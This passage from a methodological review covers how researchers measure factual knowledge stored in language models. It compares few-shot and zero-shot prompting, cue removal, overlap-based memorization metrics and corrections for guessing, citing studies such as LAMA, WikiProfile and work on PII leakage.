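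Matsutani and colleagues could recover the layout of the grid equally well with and without solved puzzles as examples, in the models whose internals they examined. The examples seem to have helped the models use information they had already extracted from the prompt. A higher few-shot score can therefore come from better in-context inference, even if no example contains the right answer.

### Examples instead of a question

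One way to avoid the problems of wording is to drop the question altogether. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, give the model a list of subject–answer pairs and then a final subject with no answer:

$$\sigma(x, r) = x_1\, y_1\, x_2\, y_2 \dots x_n\, y_n\, x.$$

Here $r$ is the relation to be tested, such as year of birth. It never appears in the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the pairs. For Einstein's year of birth, the prompt could be "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". Wu and colleagues call this a zero-prompt, many-shot estimator because it has no instructions and usually needs many pairs, and they settled on 50.

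Few-shot examples mainly show the format when the prompt contains "was born in", but they also have to show what is being asked when the prompt contains only pairs of names and birth years. Wu and colleagues demonstrate this difference with Llama 2 7B and the physicist Peter Grünberg, who was born in 1939.

| Examples in the prompt | Answer with "was born in" | Answer with pairs only |
|---|---|---|
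| Fewest (none with the wording; one pair) | Munich in 1939 | 2007 |
| Correct (two with the wording; four pairs) | 1939 | 1939 |
| Mostly or entirely wrong years | 1939 | 2007 |
| People unknown to the model | 1939 | 2022 |

Grünberg won his Nobel Prize in 2007, so after a single pair the model may have been answering a different question. This is only one example, but a larger test with Mistral 7B gave similar results. Wu and colleagues listed 200 Nobel laureates with their birth years. Replacing 40 of them with invented people had little effect on the model's predictions for the real laureates nearby, but giving 40 real laureates the wrong years considerably lowered the probability of the right answers around them.

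The invented people also test whether the model could be guessing. Mistral 7B gave their supposed birth years a probability close to zero, while the probability of the right year for real laureates levelled off at about 0.85. A long list of laureates shows roughly when laureates were born, but evidently that wasn't enough to guess a particular year. Such a list would make guessing much easier for a relation with only a few common answers, such as a person's religion, so the check needs to be repeated for each relation.

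Across 12 relations and four open models, the example pairs drew out 61% of the facts, against 45% for handwritten questions without examples. When the models only had to rank 100 possible answers, which removes most problems of format, the figures were 78% and 71%. The smaller gap suggests a good part of the first gain came from format. Putting wording back between the pairs made little difference for the one relation where Wu and colleagues tried it, and some models did slightly worse, so the gain doesn't seem to have come from leaving the wording out.

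If a model continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin", it has stored a link between Germany and Berlin like the one between France and Paris. Wu and colleagues note that the answer doesn't show whether the model connects that link with the word "capital". This matters little for a claim about what the weights store, but it would matter for a claim that the model could answer a user's question.

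### Why zero-shot isn't a neutral baseline

A zero-shot score can understate a model's knowledge because it also counts failures that have nothing to do with knowledge. For example, a scorer that checks only the first word would mark "Munich in 1939" wrong even though it contains the right year. A few-shot gain therefore doesn't prove that the prompt supplied the missing knowledge.

The size of the problem depends on how the experimenter counts such answers. When Krishna Kumar asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to classify IMDB film reviews without examples, 12.2% of its replies matched neither label. The published accuracy of 92.4% excludes these replies, and counting them as wrong would lower it to about 81%. With eight examples the model scored 93.7%, so the examples appear to add one point by the first method and as many as twelve by the second. Both methods are valid, but a paper has to state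 which one it used.

Prompts that let a model decline to answer discourage guessing, but they can also suppress right answers. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, used a prompt that told models to say "unsure" if they didn't know. Its two examples asked for the capital of China, with the answer "Beijing", and the capital of an invented country, with the answer "unsure". They then blocked "unsure", blank replies and other uninformative openings, took the most likely remaining token and let the model continue. On questions about the most popular tenth of entries in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, Llama 3 70B went from 11.2% correct to 23.0%, while Mistral 7B only went from 16.5% to 16.7%.

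The prompt kept Llama 3 70B from giving about half of the correct answers it could produce. Some of those were probably lucky guesses, since the model had to name a capital, and the 11.8-point gain isn't corrected for guessing. Blocking blank replies also fixes some formatting failures, so not all of the gain comes from reducing excessive caution.

Tao and colleagues make a stronger claim, but their evidence is weaker. They count a fact as retained if any of a model's $k$ most likely tokens shares three consecutive characters with the right answer. By this measure, Llama 3 8B scores 17.2% at $k=1$ and 57.9% at $k=5$ on DBpedia. But a model that answered "Olympic" would be counted as knowing that Washington's capital is Olympia, and a list of five plausible cities will often include the right one even if the model is guessing.

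### Real capitals and invented ones

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a model has stored the capitals of 20 countries. Each prompt lists the 20 capitals in random order, gives ten countries with their capitals as examples, and asks for the capital of one of the other ten. The model answers 95% of the prompts correctly. To see how much of this the prompt could have supplied, the experimenter invents 20 countries and 20 cities, pairs them at random, and builds prompts the same way.

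The model can't have stored the invented pairs, and the examples say nothing about the missing ones. If it picks any of the $N = 20$ cities at random, it will be right one time in 20. But if it notices that no city appears twice, it can ignore the $m = 10$ cities already used in the examples, and its chance becomes

$$\frac{1}{N-m} = \frac{1}{10}.$$

A score of around 10% on the invented countries would make 95% on the real ones strong evidence of stored knowledge. A score of 40% would mean that the prompt was revealing some answers, perhaps because the experimenter had named the capital of Brastovia "Brastov". Some real capitals also resemble their country's name (Mexico City, Luxembourg), so those questions are best left out. If the experimenter accidentally included the tested pairs among the examples, the model could score 100% on the invented countries by copying.

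The usual precaution is to exclude the right answer from the examples, as Cao and colleagues did. This works well for birthplaces, where there are thousands of possible answers. With a small set of answers, it can bias the results in either direction. If the examples show six of the seven continents, a model can get the seventh by elimination, while a model like Liu's would keep to the answers it had seen. For yes/no questions, excluding the right answer leaves examples that all have the wrong one, which is how Liu made models fail. For small sets like these, it is better to show every possible answer equally often.

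Shuffling the answers in the examples tests whether the model relies on correct pairs. "France Madrid; Spain Rome; Italy Paris; Germany" has the same format and answers as a correct list, but the pairs are wrong. If the model still answers "Berlin", it didn't need correct pairs, and the link between Germany and Berlin very probably came from its weights. If it answers "Vienna", this is poor evidence that it lacks the fact, since wrong examples can disrupt recall. The test is fairer when the prompt also contains the words "the capital of", because the pairs then don't have to convey the question.

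The experimenter should also repeat the test with different sets of examples, because a single set could make a model look much better or worse at the task than it usually is. In Liu's experiment, even with balanced and correct examples, Pythia 1B averaged 56% with a spread of 35 points either way, depending partly on the order of the examples. Qwen3 8B averaged 86% with a spread of 7 points.

Finally, researchers should report the zero-shot score with the few-shot score, count unusable replies separately, and compare the results question by question. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, BERT answered 5.94% of the questions correctly without examples but incorrectly with them, which the average score alone would not have shown.

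## How do researchers remove cues, and what does the change in score mean?

When a cue may have supplied an answer, researchers can remove the cue and ask the question again. They might mask a word, delete a passage, replace the passage with an unrelated one, or cut the question short. They can also leave the prompts unchanged and count only the questions whose prompts share little text with their answers. The score usually falls with any of these methods, but the reason is harder to determine, because the cue may have supplied information the model hadn't stored or helped it retrieve information it had.

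We can illustrate what each method changes with a prompt that puts an invented note before the question about Conti: "Conti grew up beside the Arno. He left Florence for Vienna as a young man, and people there called him the Florentine. Conti was born in ___".

### Masking the answer

The smallest change is to blank out the answer wherever it appears. In the note, this hides "Florence", but a model could still infer the city from the mention of the Arno or from "the Florentine".

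Cao and colleagues measured how much this matters in an experiment with BERT-large. They preceded each LAMA question with the first paragraph of a document that a search system had found for the subject and relation. Mean precision rose from 30.36% to 41.44%. When they masked the answer in those paragraphs, precision was 35.66%, so masking removed only about half of the gain.

They then had BERT fill in the masked word in the paragraph itself and compared the questions where it succeeded with those where it failed. The last two rows of the table divide the questions in the first row.

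| Paragraph | Share of questions (%) | Precision without it (%) | Precision with it (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 45.30 | 34.83 | 64.13 | +29.30 |
| Lacks the answer | 54.70 | 25.37 | 23.26 | −2.11 |
| Answer masked, BERT can restore it | 60.23 of the first row | 39.58 | 60.82 | +21.24 |
| Answer masked, BERT can't restore it | 39.77 of the first row | 28.84 | 35.83 | +6.99 |

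Cao and colleagues found that BERT did slightly worse when given paragraphs without the answer and much better when given paragraphs that contained it. Paragraphs of the second kind still helped after the researchers masked the answer, mainly where BERT could work out the missing word. They conclude that context helps mostly by leaking the answer.

That is probably right for most of the gain, but the split doesn't fully separate leakage from stored knowledge. BERT might restore "Florence" in "He left ___ for Vienna" because the note mentions the Arno, or because it had stored a link between Conti and Florence. BERT also scored almost 11 points higher on the restorable questions without a paragraph, which could mean that it had stored more of those facts or that their answers were easier to guess. An experimenter could check by replacing Conti's name in the note with an invented one before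 having BERT fill in the blank. If BERT still writes "Florence", the rest of the note is enough to restore the city.

The 6.99-point gain in the last row also has several possible explanations. Those paragraphs may have contained weaker hints, indicated what type of answer to give, or helped BERT retrieve a fact that the question alone did not elicit.

### Deleting the passage or replacing it

Deleting the whole passage removes every cue in it, including any that the experimenter hasn't noticed. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun et al., 2025) tested nine models this way on three sets of questions that require facts from several documents. Without the documents, GPT-4o still gave the exact reference answer to 35% of the questions in 2WikiMQA, 41% in HotpotQA and 27% in MuSiQue. With the documents, it scored 72% on 2WikiMQA and 69% on HotpotQA. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, scored 27%, 28% and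 7% on the three sets without the documents.

Fang and colleagues want to test how well models read, so they treat a right answer without the documents as a leak that spoils the question. In an elicitation experiment, the same answer would be fairly good evidence that the model had stored something, because the model has only the question to infer from. But it doesn't show what the model stored. HotpotQA takes its documents from Wikipedia, so a model could have learned the facts there without ever seeing the benchmark. Some right answers will also be guesses, because HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA both include questions that compare two named people or things, and a blind guess at those is right about half the time. Fang and colleagues don't correct for guessing.

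They also ran two tests that kept the documents and changed the question. In one, they rephrased the question without changing its meaning, and took a lower score as a sign that the model had memorised the original. Qwen3-8B fell from 83% to 50% on 2WikiMQA. But four of the nine models did better on the rephrased questions, and Phi-4 rose from 63% to 80%. Memorisation can't explain these gains. Rephrasing seems to move scores in both directions, much as changing the template did on LAMA.

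In the other test, they altered the question so that the original answer was no longer correct. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the altered HotpotQA questions. It may have memorised those answers, but they also appear in the documents, so a model that missed the change to the question could have found them there. The framework treats a question as leaked if any one of the three tests flags it. With DeepSeek-R1 as the model under test, it flagged and rewrote 71% of the HotpotQA questions. That figure reflects the breadth of the criterion more than how much the model had memorised.

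When researchers delete a passage, the prompt also becomes shorter and no longer looks like a reading exercise. If the instructions still mention a passage, the model may reply that it can't find one, and a scorer would mark that reply wrong whether or not the model had stored the answer. Researchers can avoid these problems by replacing the passage with an irrelevant one of about the same length.

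Irrelevant text can itself lower a model's score, though. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* gave BERT-large passages borrowed from other questions about the same relation. For example, a question about Conti's birthplace would come with a passage about someone born in another city. Average precision fell by 0.5 points when a special marker separated the question from the passage, and by 12.4 points, or about 40% of the original score, without the marker. BERT's weights were the same in both cases, so the larger drop can't mean that it had stored fewer facts.

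Borrowed passages are distracting replacements because each one offers a plausible wrong answer. A paragraph about the weather would distract the model less, but it would also remove any hint that the answer is a city. It therefore makes sense to delete the passage in one run and use each kind of replacement in a separate run. If the three scores are close, then length, format and distraction probably don't explain much of the change.

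### Cutting the question short

Researchers can also remove so much of a question that nobody could answer it from what remains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with mathematics problems. One problem in MATH-500, a widely used benchmark, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only this opening, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, completed the original problem word for word with "it true that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n^{\text{th}}$ power?" and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B invented a different problem and answered that one.

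Wu and colleagues repeated this across several benchmarks. They gave the model the first 60% of each problem and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly and how often its reply contained the right answer.

| Model | Problems | Rest of problem reproduced (%) | Right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 2.0 |
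| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Given only the first 40% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reproduced 39.2% of the endings and got 41.2% of the answers right.

LiveMathBench is an important control because its problems were new. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B could guess how a typical problem ends, it should have done so for some of these too. AIME, an American school competition, allows a closer comparison because its 2024 and 2025 papers have the same style. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025. Given 80%, it completed 17 from 2024 and 5 from 2025. A model can therefore sometimes guess the last fifth of a new problem, and an experimenter who cuts too little text will mistake those guesses for memory.

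This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had stored the text of many MATH-500 problems, but weaker evidence that it had stored the answers, because the model is good at mathematics and may solve a problem once it has recalled the whole text. Wu and colleagues found that its replies contained coherent reasoning and Python code that it never ran, and they suggest that its training data included worked solutions. But a model trained on a lot of mathematics may write like that about any problem.

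Changing a number in the full problem would help distinguish recall from calculation. Replacing $2^{24}$ with $2^{36}$ changes the right answer from 7 to 8. A model that still outputs 7 is very likely repeating a stored answer. If it outputs 8, it can evidently do the calculation, though it might still have recalled the 7 when given the original problem.

The scoring also counts a few accidentally correct answers, because it checks only the final number. Llama, for example, got one 2025 AIME problem right through faulty reasoning. Truncation also requires a text long enough to cut. It can show that a model has stored a particular document or test question, which is useful when the claim is about what was in the training data, but it can't be used on a prompt as short as "Conti was born in ___".

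### Keeping only prompts that share little with the answer

Some cues are easier to measure than to remove. Suppose a researcher gives a model the name Anna Bergqvist and asks for her email address, and the model correctly answers anna.bergqvist@gmail.com. The model may have built the address from her name.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, re-examined this kind of leak in 32 languages. For a prompt $p$ and a target $s$, such as an email address or phone number, they measure how much of the target already appears in the prompt:

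$$c(s,p) = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(\nu(s),\, \nu(p))}{|\nu(s)|}.$$

Here $\nu$ lowercases text and removes spaces and punctuation, LCS is the length of the longest unbroken string of characters that the two texts share, and $|\nu(s)|$ is the length of the target. An overlap of 0 means the prompt and target share no characters, and 1 means the prompt contains the whole target. For email addresses, Luo and colleagues calculate the overlap separately for the part before the @ and for the domain without its ending, then average the two, weighted by length.

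If the prompt is "name: Anna Bergqvist, email:" and the address is annabergqvist@gmail.com, all 13 letters of "annabergqvist" appear in the prompt. So do four of the five letters in "gmail", because "email" contains "mail". The overlap is $(13 + 4)/18 = 0.94$. If her address were kestrel77@gmail.com, the longest string that the part before the @ shares with the prompt would be "st", and the overlap would be $(2+4)/14 = 0.43$. A model that produced the second address would almost certainly have got it from its training data.

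They then calculate the hit rate among targets whose overlap is below some threshold $\tau$:

$$HR(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[\,s \subseteq \hat{s}(p)\,] \;\big|\; c(s,p) < \tau\,\big].$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\,s \subseteq \hat{s}(p)\,]$ is 1 if the model's output $\hat{s}(p)$ contains the whole target and 0 otherwise, so $HR(\tau)$ is the share of low-overlap targets that the model reproduces. Luo and colleagues call the model's reproduction of these targets cue-resistant memorization.

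The largest model Luo and colleagues tested was mGPT3-13B. Its training data is public, so they could check which email addresses it had seen. They gave it the 100 tokens that came before each address in the training text, and it completed 527 addresses correctly, or 1.08%. Overlap averaged 0.90 for these hits and 0.50 for the misses, and the hit rate was close to zero among targets with an overlap below 0.5. For phone numbers, overlap averaged 0.85 for hits and 0.18 for misses. Many of the phone number hits came from prompts that already contained a nearly identical number, such as a fax line that differed by one or two digits. Luo and colleagues conclude that cues explain reported leaks better than memorisation does.

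Overlap alone doesn't establish this, because a model that had memorised Anna's Gmail address would also produce a high-overlap hit, and the threshold would discard it. A low hit rate at low overlap is also partly expected, because the model has to supply more of the characters from memory. Better evidence comes from 16,826 test items with email addresses that were not in the training data. At every threshold, the model's hit rate on these addresses was almost the same as on the ones it had seen. If it had memorised many of the seen addresses, it should have done noticeably better on them.

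The conclusion is well supported for these models on average, but a few individual completions don't fit it. mGPT3-13B completed one Belarusian email address with an overlap of zero, and one English and one Swedish phone number with overlaps of 0.20 and 0.33. When asked to list personal email addresses without being given any names, it produced 140 real ones, though Luo and colleagues say that such outputs often included generic addresses such as info@. These cases hardly affect an average over tens of thousands of items, but they would matter to a person whose private number was among them.

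It's also unclear how far the result extends to larger models. When Luo and colleagues tested GPT-J-6B, an older English model, on emails from the company Enron, overlap averaged 0.77 for hits and 0.55 for misses, a much smaller gap. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested OLMo 3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, whose entire training corpus they could search. On a measure of near-verbatim copying from training documents, OLMo 3 scored 0.025 with no prompt and 0.009 when given the openings of training documents. Most of what the models reproduced without a prompt was duplicated text, such as software licences, code and templates. The study didn't test personal data, so it doesn't directly contradict Luo and colleagues, but it does show that a model can reproduce a lot of stored text without any cue. Both studies used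 models far smaller than today's leading ones.

The formula also measures only shared spelling. "The composer from the capital of Tuscany" has almost no overlap with "Florence", but it still identifies the city. A low overlap therefore doesn't guarantee that a prompt is free of cues when a model could infer the fact from meaning.

### Have all the cues gone?

To check for cues that a formula would miss, researchers can give a guesser only part of the input and see whether it beats chance, as Balepur and colleagues did with answer options. The method comes from work on datasets such as SNLI, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If the second sentence contains no cues, a classifier that sees only that sentence should do no better than chance. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input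 Baselines*, trained one that was right 70.10% of the time, because the people who wrote the second sentences had favoured certain words for certain labels.

"Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines" mainly argues that a dataset can still contain cues even if a model that sees only part of each input fails to find them. The paper uses altered versions of SNLI, a dataset of labeled sentence pairs, to show this. One version replaces the first sentence of each pair with the correct label, such as "Entailment", and includes each second sentence three times, once with each label. A model that sees only the second sentence can't beat chance, but a model that sees both can score 100% by copying the label, without understanding anything.

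A guesser that saw only the first sentence would detect that trick, so Feng and colleagues made another version that neither guesser could solve. They put one code word in each sentence. When the second sentence contains B, the label is "entailment" if the first contains A, "contradiction" if it contains C and "neutral" if it contains E. Since B appears with all three labels, a guesser can't infer the label from B alone.

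The same thing can happen in an elicitation prompt. For example, one sentence might say that one Conti brother was born in Rome and the other in Florence, and a later sentence that the composer wasn't the one from Rome. A guesser that saw only one of these sentences might do poorly, because neither settles the answer alone, but together they imply that the composer was born in Florence.

Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real dataset. When they gave their classifier the second sentence and only the last noun of the first, its accuracy rose from 70.10% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples that had seemed hard. For "The young boy is crying", the extra word was "camera", and the classifier correctly chose "contradiction". In similar training examples, the children near cameras were smiling.

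A weak guesser can also miss cues that the target model could use. Feng and colleagues mention SWAG, a multiple-choice test whose makers chose wrong answers that fooled a group of simpler classifiers. BERT then solved it easily from the full questions. Ovcharov's judicial exam had the same problem, since GPT-5.6 could exploit answer options that Claude Haiku 4.5 couldn't. An input-only baseline should therefore use the target model's full prompt and a guesser at least as capable as the target. But a strong guesser has probably stored many of the facts itself, so its score would no longer measure guessing alone.

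If the guesser succeeds, there is a cue, but the target model may not be using it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes earlier work by Srikanth and Rudinger, who tested this by editing the inputs and checking how the full model responded. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) similarly tests AI judges that look for the error in a record of another system's work. It moves a cue, leaves the error where it was, and checks whether the judge's answer follows the cue. In the note about Conti, an experimenter could change the Arno to the Tiber and remove the other hints. If the model's answer then changed from Florence to Rome, the model was using the river as a cue.

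### Correcting for guesses

After an experimenter removes the cues, the remaining right answers still include lucky guesses. The correction for yes/no questions, $k = (a-g)/(1-g)$, also works here.

Suppose a model gets 41% of a set of questions right without the passage ($a$), and the experimenter estimates that a model without the facts would get 18% ($g$). (Both figures are invented.) The share of facts it knows is then

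$$k = \frac{0.41 - 0.18}{1 - 0.18} = \frac{0.23}{0.82} \approx 0.28.$$

Out of 100 questions, the model knows about 28 and correctly guesses about 13 of the other 72 (18%). Subtracting the guess rate directly from the score would give 23%, which is too low because the model guesses only when it doesn't know the answer. The formula can't identify which 28 of the 41 right answers the model knew. With only 100 questions, the estimate is also uncertain by about 12 points either way, even if the experimenter knows $g$ exactly.

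The formula assumes that the model always answers correctly when it has stored a fact, and that $g$ is its real rate of correct guesses on the questions it doesn't know. The second assumption often fails. If the model knows the famous composers but not the obscure ones, which are harder to guess, the real rate on the unknown questions might be 10%, and $k$ would be 0.34. If the experimenter used a weak guesser, a problem Feng and colleagues warn about, the target model's real rate might be 25%, and $k$ would be 0.21.

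As with the invented capitals, the best way to measure $g$ is on equally guessable questions that the model can't have learned. The unseen email addresses of Luo and colleagues come close to meeting that standard. Because the model did about equally well on seen and unseen addresses at every overlap threshold, $a$ and $g$ are nearly equal, and the estimate of $k$ is close to zero.

### Right only with the cue

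*Auditing Failure Attribution* points out that the difference between two accuracies equals gains minus losses. As with few-shot examples, researchers therefore need to compare the results question by question. For cue removal, they need to sort the questions into four groups by whether the model was right with the cue and whether it was right without it.

*How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* includes enough detail to do this for BERT-large on the T-REx part of LAMA, with passages from the same search system that Cao and colleagues later used. The paper gives the second and third figures in this table, and the others follow by subtraction.

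| With the passage | Without it | Share of questions (%) | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 26.0 | BERT had stored the fact, or guessed it from the name or wording |
| Right | Wrong | 17.2 | BERT took the answer from the passage, or the passage helped it recall a stored fact |
| Wrong | Right | 6.3 | The passage disrupted recall or a lucky guess |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50.5 | BERT hadn't stored the fact, or neither prompt brought it out |

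The average gain was about 11 points, but nearly a quarter of the answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. With the irrelevant passages, the average on these questions barely changed, although 3.3% of them went from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong. An experimenter who looked only at the averages might conclude that irrelevant text has no effect.

The 17.2% that BERT got right only with the passage are the hardest to interpret. Suppose two models both answer "Rome" to the bare question about Conti and "Florence" after a note that mentions the Arno. One has never encountered Conti and infers the city from the river. The other has stored his birthplace but recalls it only when the note mentions the Arno. The two models' answers match in both conditions, so their scores can't distinguish them.

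Looking at the passages helps a little. For 14.0 of the 17.2 points, the passage contained the answer, which makes copying the likelier explanation, though it doesn't rule out that BERT had stored the fact as well. For the other 3.2 points, the answer wasn't there, so BERT may have inferred it or recalled it with help. Some of these may also be chance, because irrelevant passages that lacked the answer turned 2.4% of the questions right too. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since more of the irrelevant passages presumably lacked the answer.)

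The result depends heavily on how this group is classified. If BERT had stored none of these facts, its stored knowledge covers at most the 32.3% of questions it answered correctly without the passage. If it had stored all of them, that limit rises to 49.5%. To narrow the range, an experimenter needs to know how often a similar model that had never learned the facts would answer correctly when given the same passages.

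## Can a test without cues miss knowledge that is stored?

Removing a cue can make a model look ignorant of a fact it has stored. Of the two models that answer "Florence" only after the note about the Arno, one infers the answer from the note. The other has stored Conti's birthplace but retrieves it only when the note accompanies the question.

An experiment with invented people shows that a bare question can miss many stored facts. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) describes models trained on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Almost all of these details were random, so a name gave no clue to them. The models were then trained on questions about half of the people and tested on the other half. Accuracy was 9.7% when each person had one biography, always in the same sentence order,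 and 96.6% when each had five versions with different wording and shuffled sentences.

Both sets of biographies contained the same facts. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that varied biographies tie a fact more closely to the person's name. After reading only one fixed biography of a person, a model may link the person's employer to the sentences before it, so a question that contains only the name lacks the text the model needs to recall the employer. By contrast, when prompts permitted "unsure", the model could have produced the answer but responded "unsure" instead.

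### Putting the original text back

If a fact is tied to the text around it, researchers can try putting that text back. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, did this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten tasks for each. A Gemini model selected the facts and wrote the questions, and another copy graded the answers. Each model attempted every task eight times with thinking and eight times without. (Thinking means writing out intermediate text before the answer.)

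One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The ten tasks for this fact are:

- two that supply the article's text up to Paterson's name, and ask the model either to continue it or to name the bassist;
- two differently worded questions that ask for the bassist without the article;
- two reverse questions, also without the article, that ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians;
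- multiple-choice versions of the last four questions.

A model passes a task if more than half of its gradable answers are right. Calderon and colleagues say that a model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two tasks with the article's text, and *knows* the fact if it passes all four open questions without the text. They always measure encoding with thinking off, because a model could use thinking to infer a fact it hadn't stored.

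| Model | Encoded (%) | Encoded, known without thinking (%) | Encoded, known only with thinking (%) | Encoded, not known either way (%) | Not encoded, known only with thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 |

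GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. (The paper's introduction gives 25% to 33%, while its results section and a blog post about the study, *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), give 26% to 34%.) Calderon and colleagues conclude that most factual errors by leading models come from failing to recall stored facts ("lost keys") and few from facts that were never stored ("empty shelves").

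The clearest evidence that a test without cues can miss stored knowledge comes from rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Low page views are therefore a poor reason to assume that a current model hasn't stored a fact, though the assumption was safer for the much smaller models that Saynova and colleagues tested.

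Reverse questions were also harder than direct ones. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. A model that learned "A is B" often can't answer "What is B?" with "A", a weakness researchers call the reversal curse. In the multiple-choice versions, however, reverse questions were no harder, and nine of the 13 models did better on them.

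### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

The article's text might let a model guess the answer, which would make the encoding figures too high. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having Gemini reject answers that were trivial or guessable, and 36% of the 33,709 candidate answers passed the final screening. But they didn't measure how often a model could guess the remaining ones. One question is which existing highway most of US 1 followed, and the answer is the Atlantic Highway. A model that had stored only the fact that US 1 runs down the East Coast might guess that.

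They also didn't give the passages to a model that had never learned the facts. Gemma 3 1B is a rough substitute. It passed at least one of the tasks with article text for 14.3% of the facts, including any it had stored, so a small model evidently can't infer most of the answers from the passages. GPT-5 might still infer much more from them, just as it could exploit answer options that a weaker model couldn't.

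The scoring rules widen the gap as well, because a model needs only one success to encode a fact but four to know it. Suppose that the article's text doesn't help at all, and that a model passes each task with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{encoded}) = 1-(1-p)^2, \qquad P(\text{known}) = p^4.$$

If $p$ is 0.9, the model encodes 99% of the facts and knows 66%. This 33-point gap is about as large as GPT-5's, even though the model does equally well with and without the text.

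The same rules can make a small difference between popular and rare facts look large. If $p$ is 0.96 for popular facts and 0.89 for rare ones, the model counts as encoding 99.8% of popular facts and 98.8% of rare ones, but as knowing 85% and 63%. The last two figures nearly match Gemini 3 Pro's recall rates. But a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the rules must account for less of the gap than this calculation suggests. To find out how much less, researchers would need to compare single tasks, such as one question with the article's text and the same question without it.

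The paper's robustness checks don't settle this. Calderon and colleagues changed the pass mark from 50% to values as high as 99% and the findings held, but they kept the "any" and "all" rules. They also compared different wordings of the same questions 104 times and found no significant differences. But two wordings can have equal average scores while the model fails on different facts under each, and each of those failures counts under the "all" rule.

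Reverse questions alone also account for about half of GPT-5's recall failures, although neither encoding task tests the reverse direction. GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65% of the facts it encoded, and passed the two direct questions for 82.9%.

Calderon and colleagues count these as failures to recall a stored fact, because the models could pick the right answer to a reverse question from four options. But a model can do this with only the forward link, from a band to its bassist. If Love and Money is one of the options, the model can recall that band's bassist and check whether he is Bobby Paterson.

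The study still gives good evidence that models store facts that a bare question doesn't bring out. A model fails a question only if at least half of its gradable answers are wrong, so a failure is more than an occasional slip. Many of the answers it then gives with the article's text would be very hard to guess. But the estimate of a quarter to a third depends on asking four questions, two of them in reverse, so it shouldn't be used as a general rate at which bare questions miss stored knowledge.

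### Does thinking recall a fact or derive it?

Among models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It recovered only 5% to 15% of the facts they hadn't encoded (or up to 20%, according to another passage in the paper). Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for the gains:

- thinking makes the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by chance;
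- the model derives the answer from other facts it has stored;
- thinking helps the model find the stored answer.

The models trained to think gave the right answer more consistently across their eight attempts, whereas more varied answers would have made them less consistent. Variety seems a better explanation for the Gemma 3 models, which did not have this training and were only instructed to reason step by step. With that instruction, they were more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right most of the time.

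Choosing between derivation and recall is harder. Calderon and colleagues favour recall because each fact takes only one step to look up and because the gains from thinking were concentrated on encoded facts, whereas derivation should also work for facts the model hasn't stored. They acknowledge that a model without a particular fact may also lack the related facts it would need to derive it. The comparison also rests on few unencoded facts for the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40, and thinking recovered about six of them. Those six could be derivations, educated guesses, or stored facts that the encoding tasks missed.

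Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models whose thinking can be switched on and off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. Each model answered two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, with up to 100 attempts per question. Thinking increased the share of questions with at least one right answer for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. It didn't help more on questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps, although we would expect it to if it mainly helped models derive answers. This estimate is imprecise because there were few such questions.

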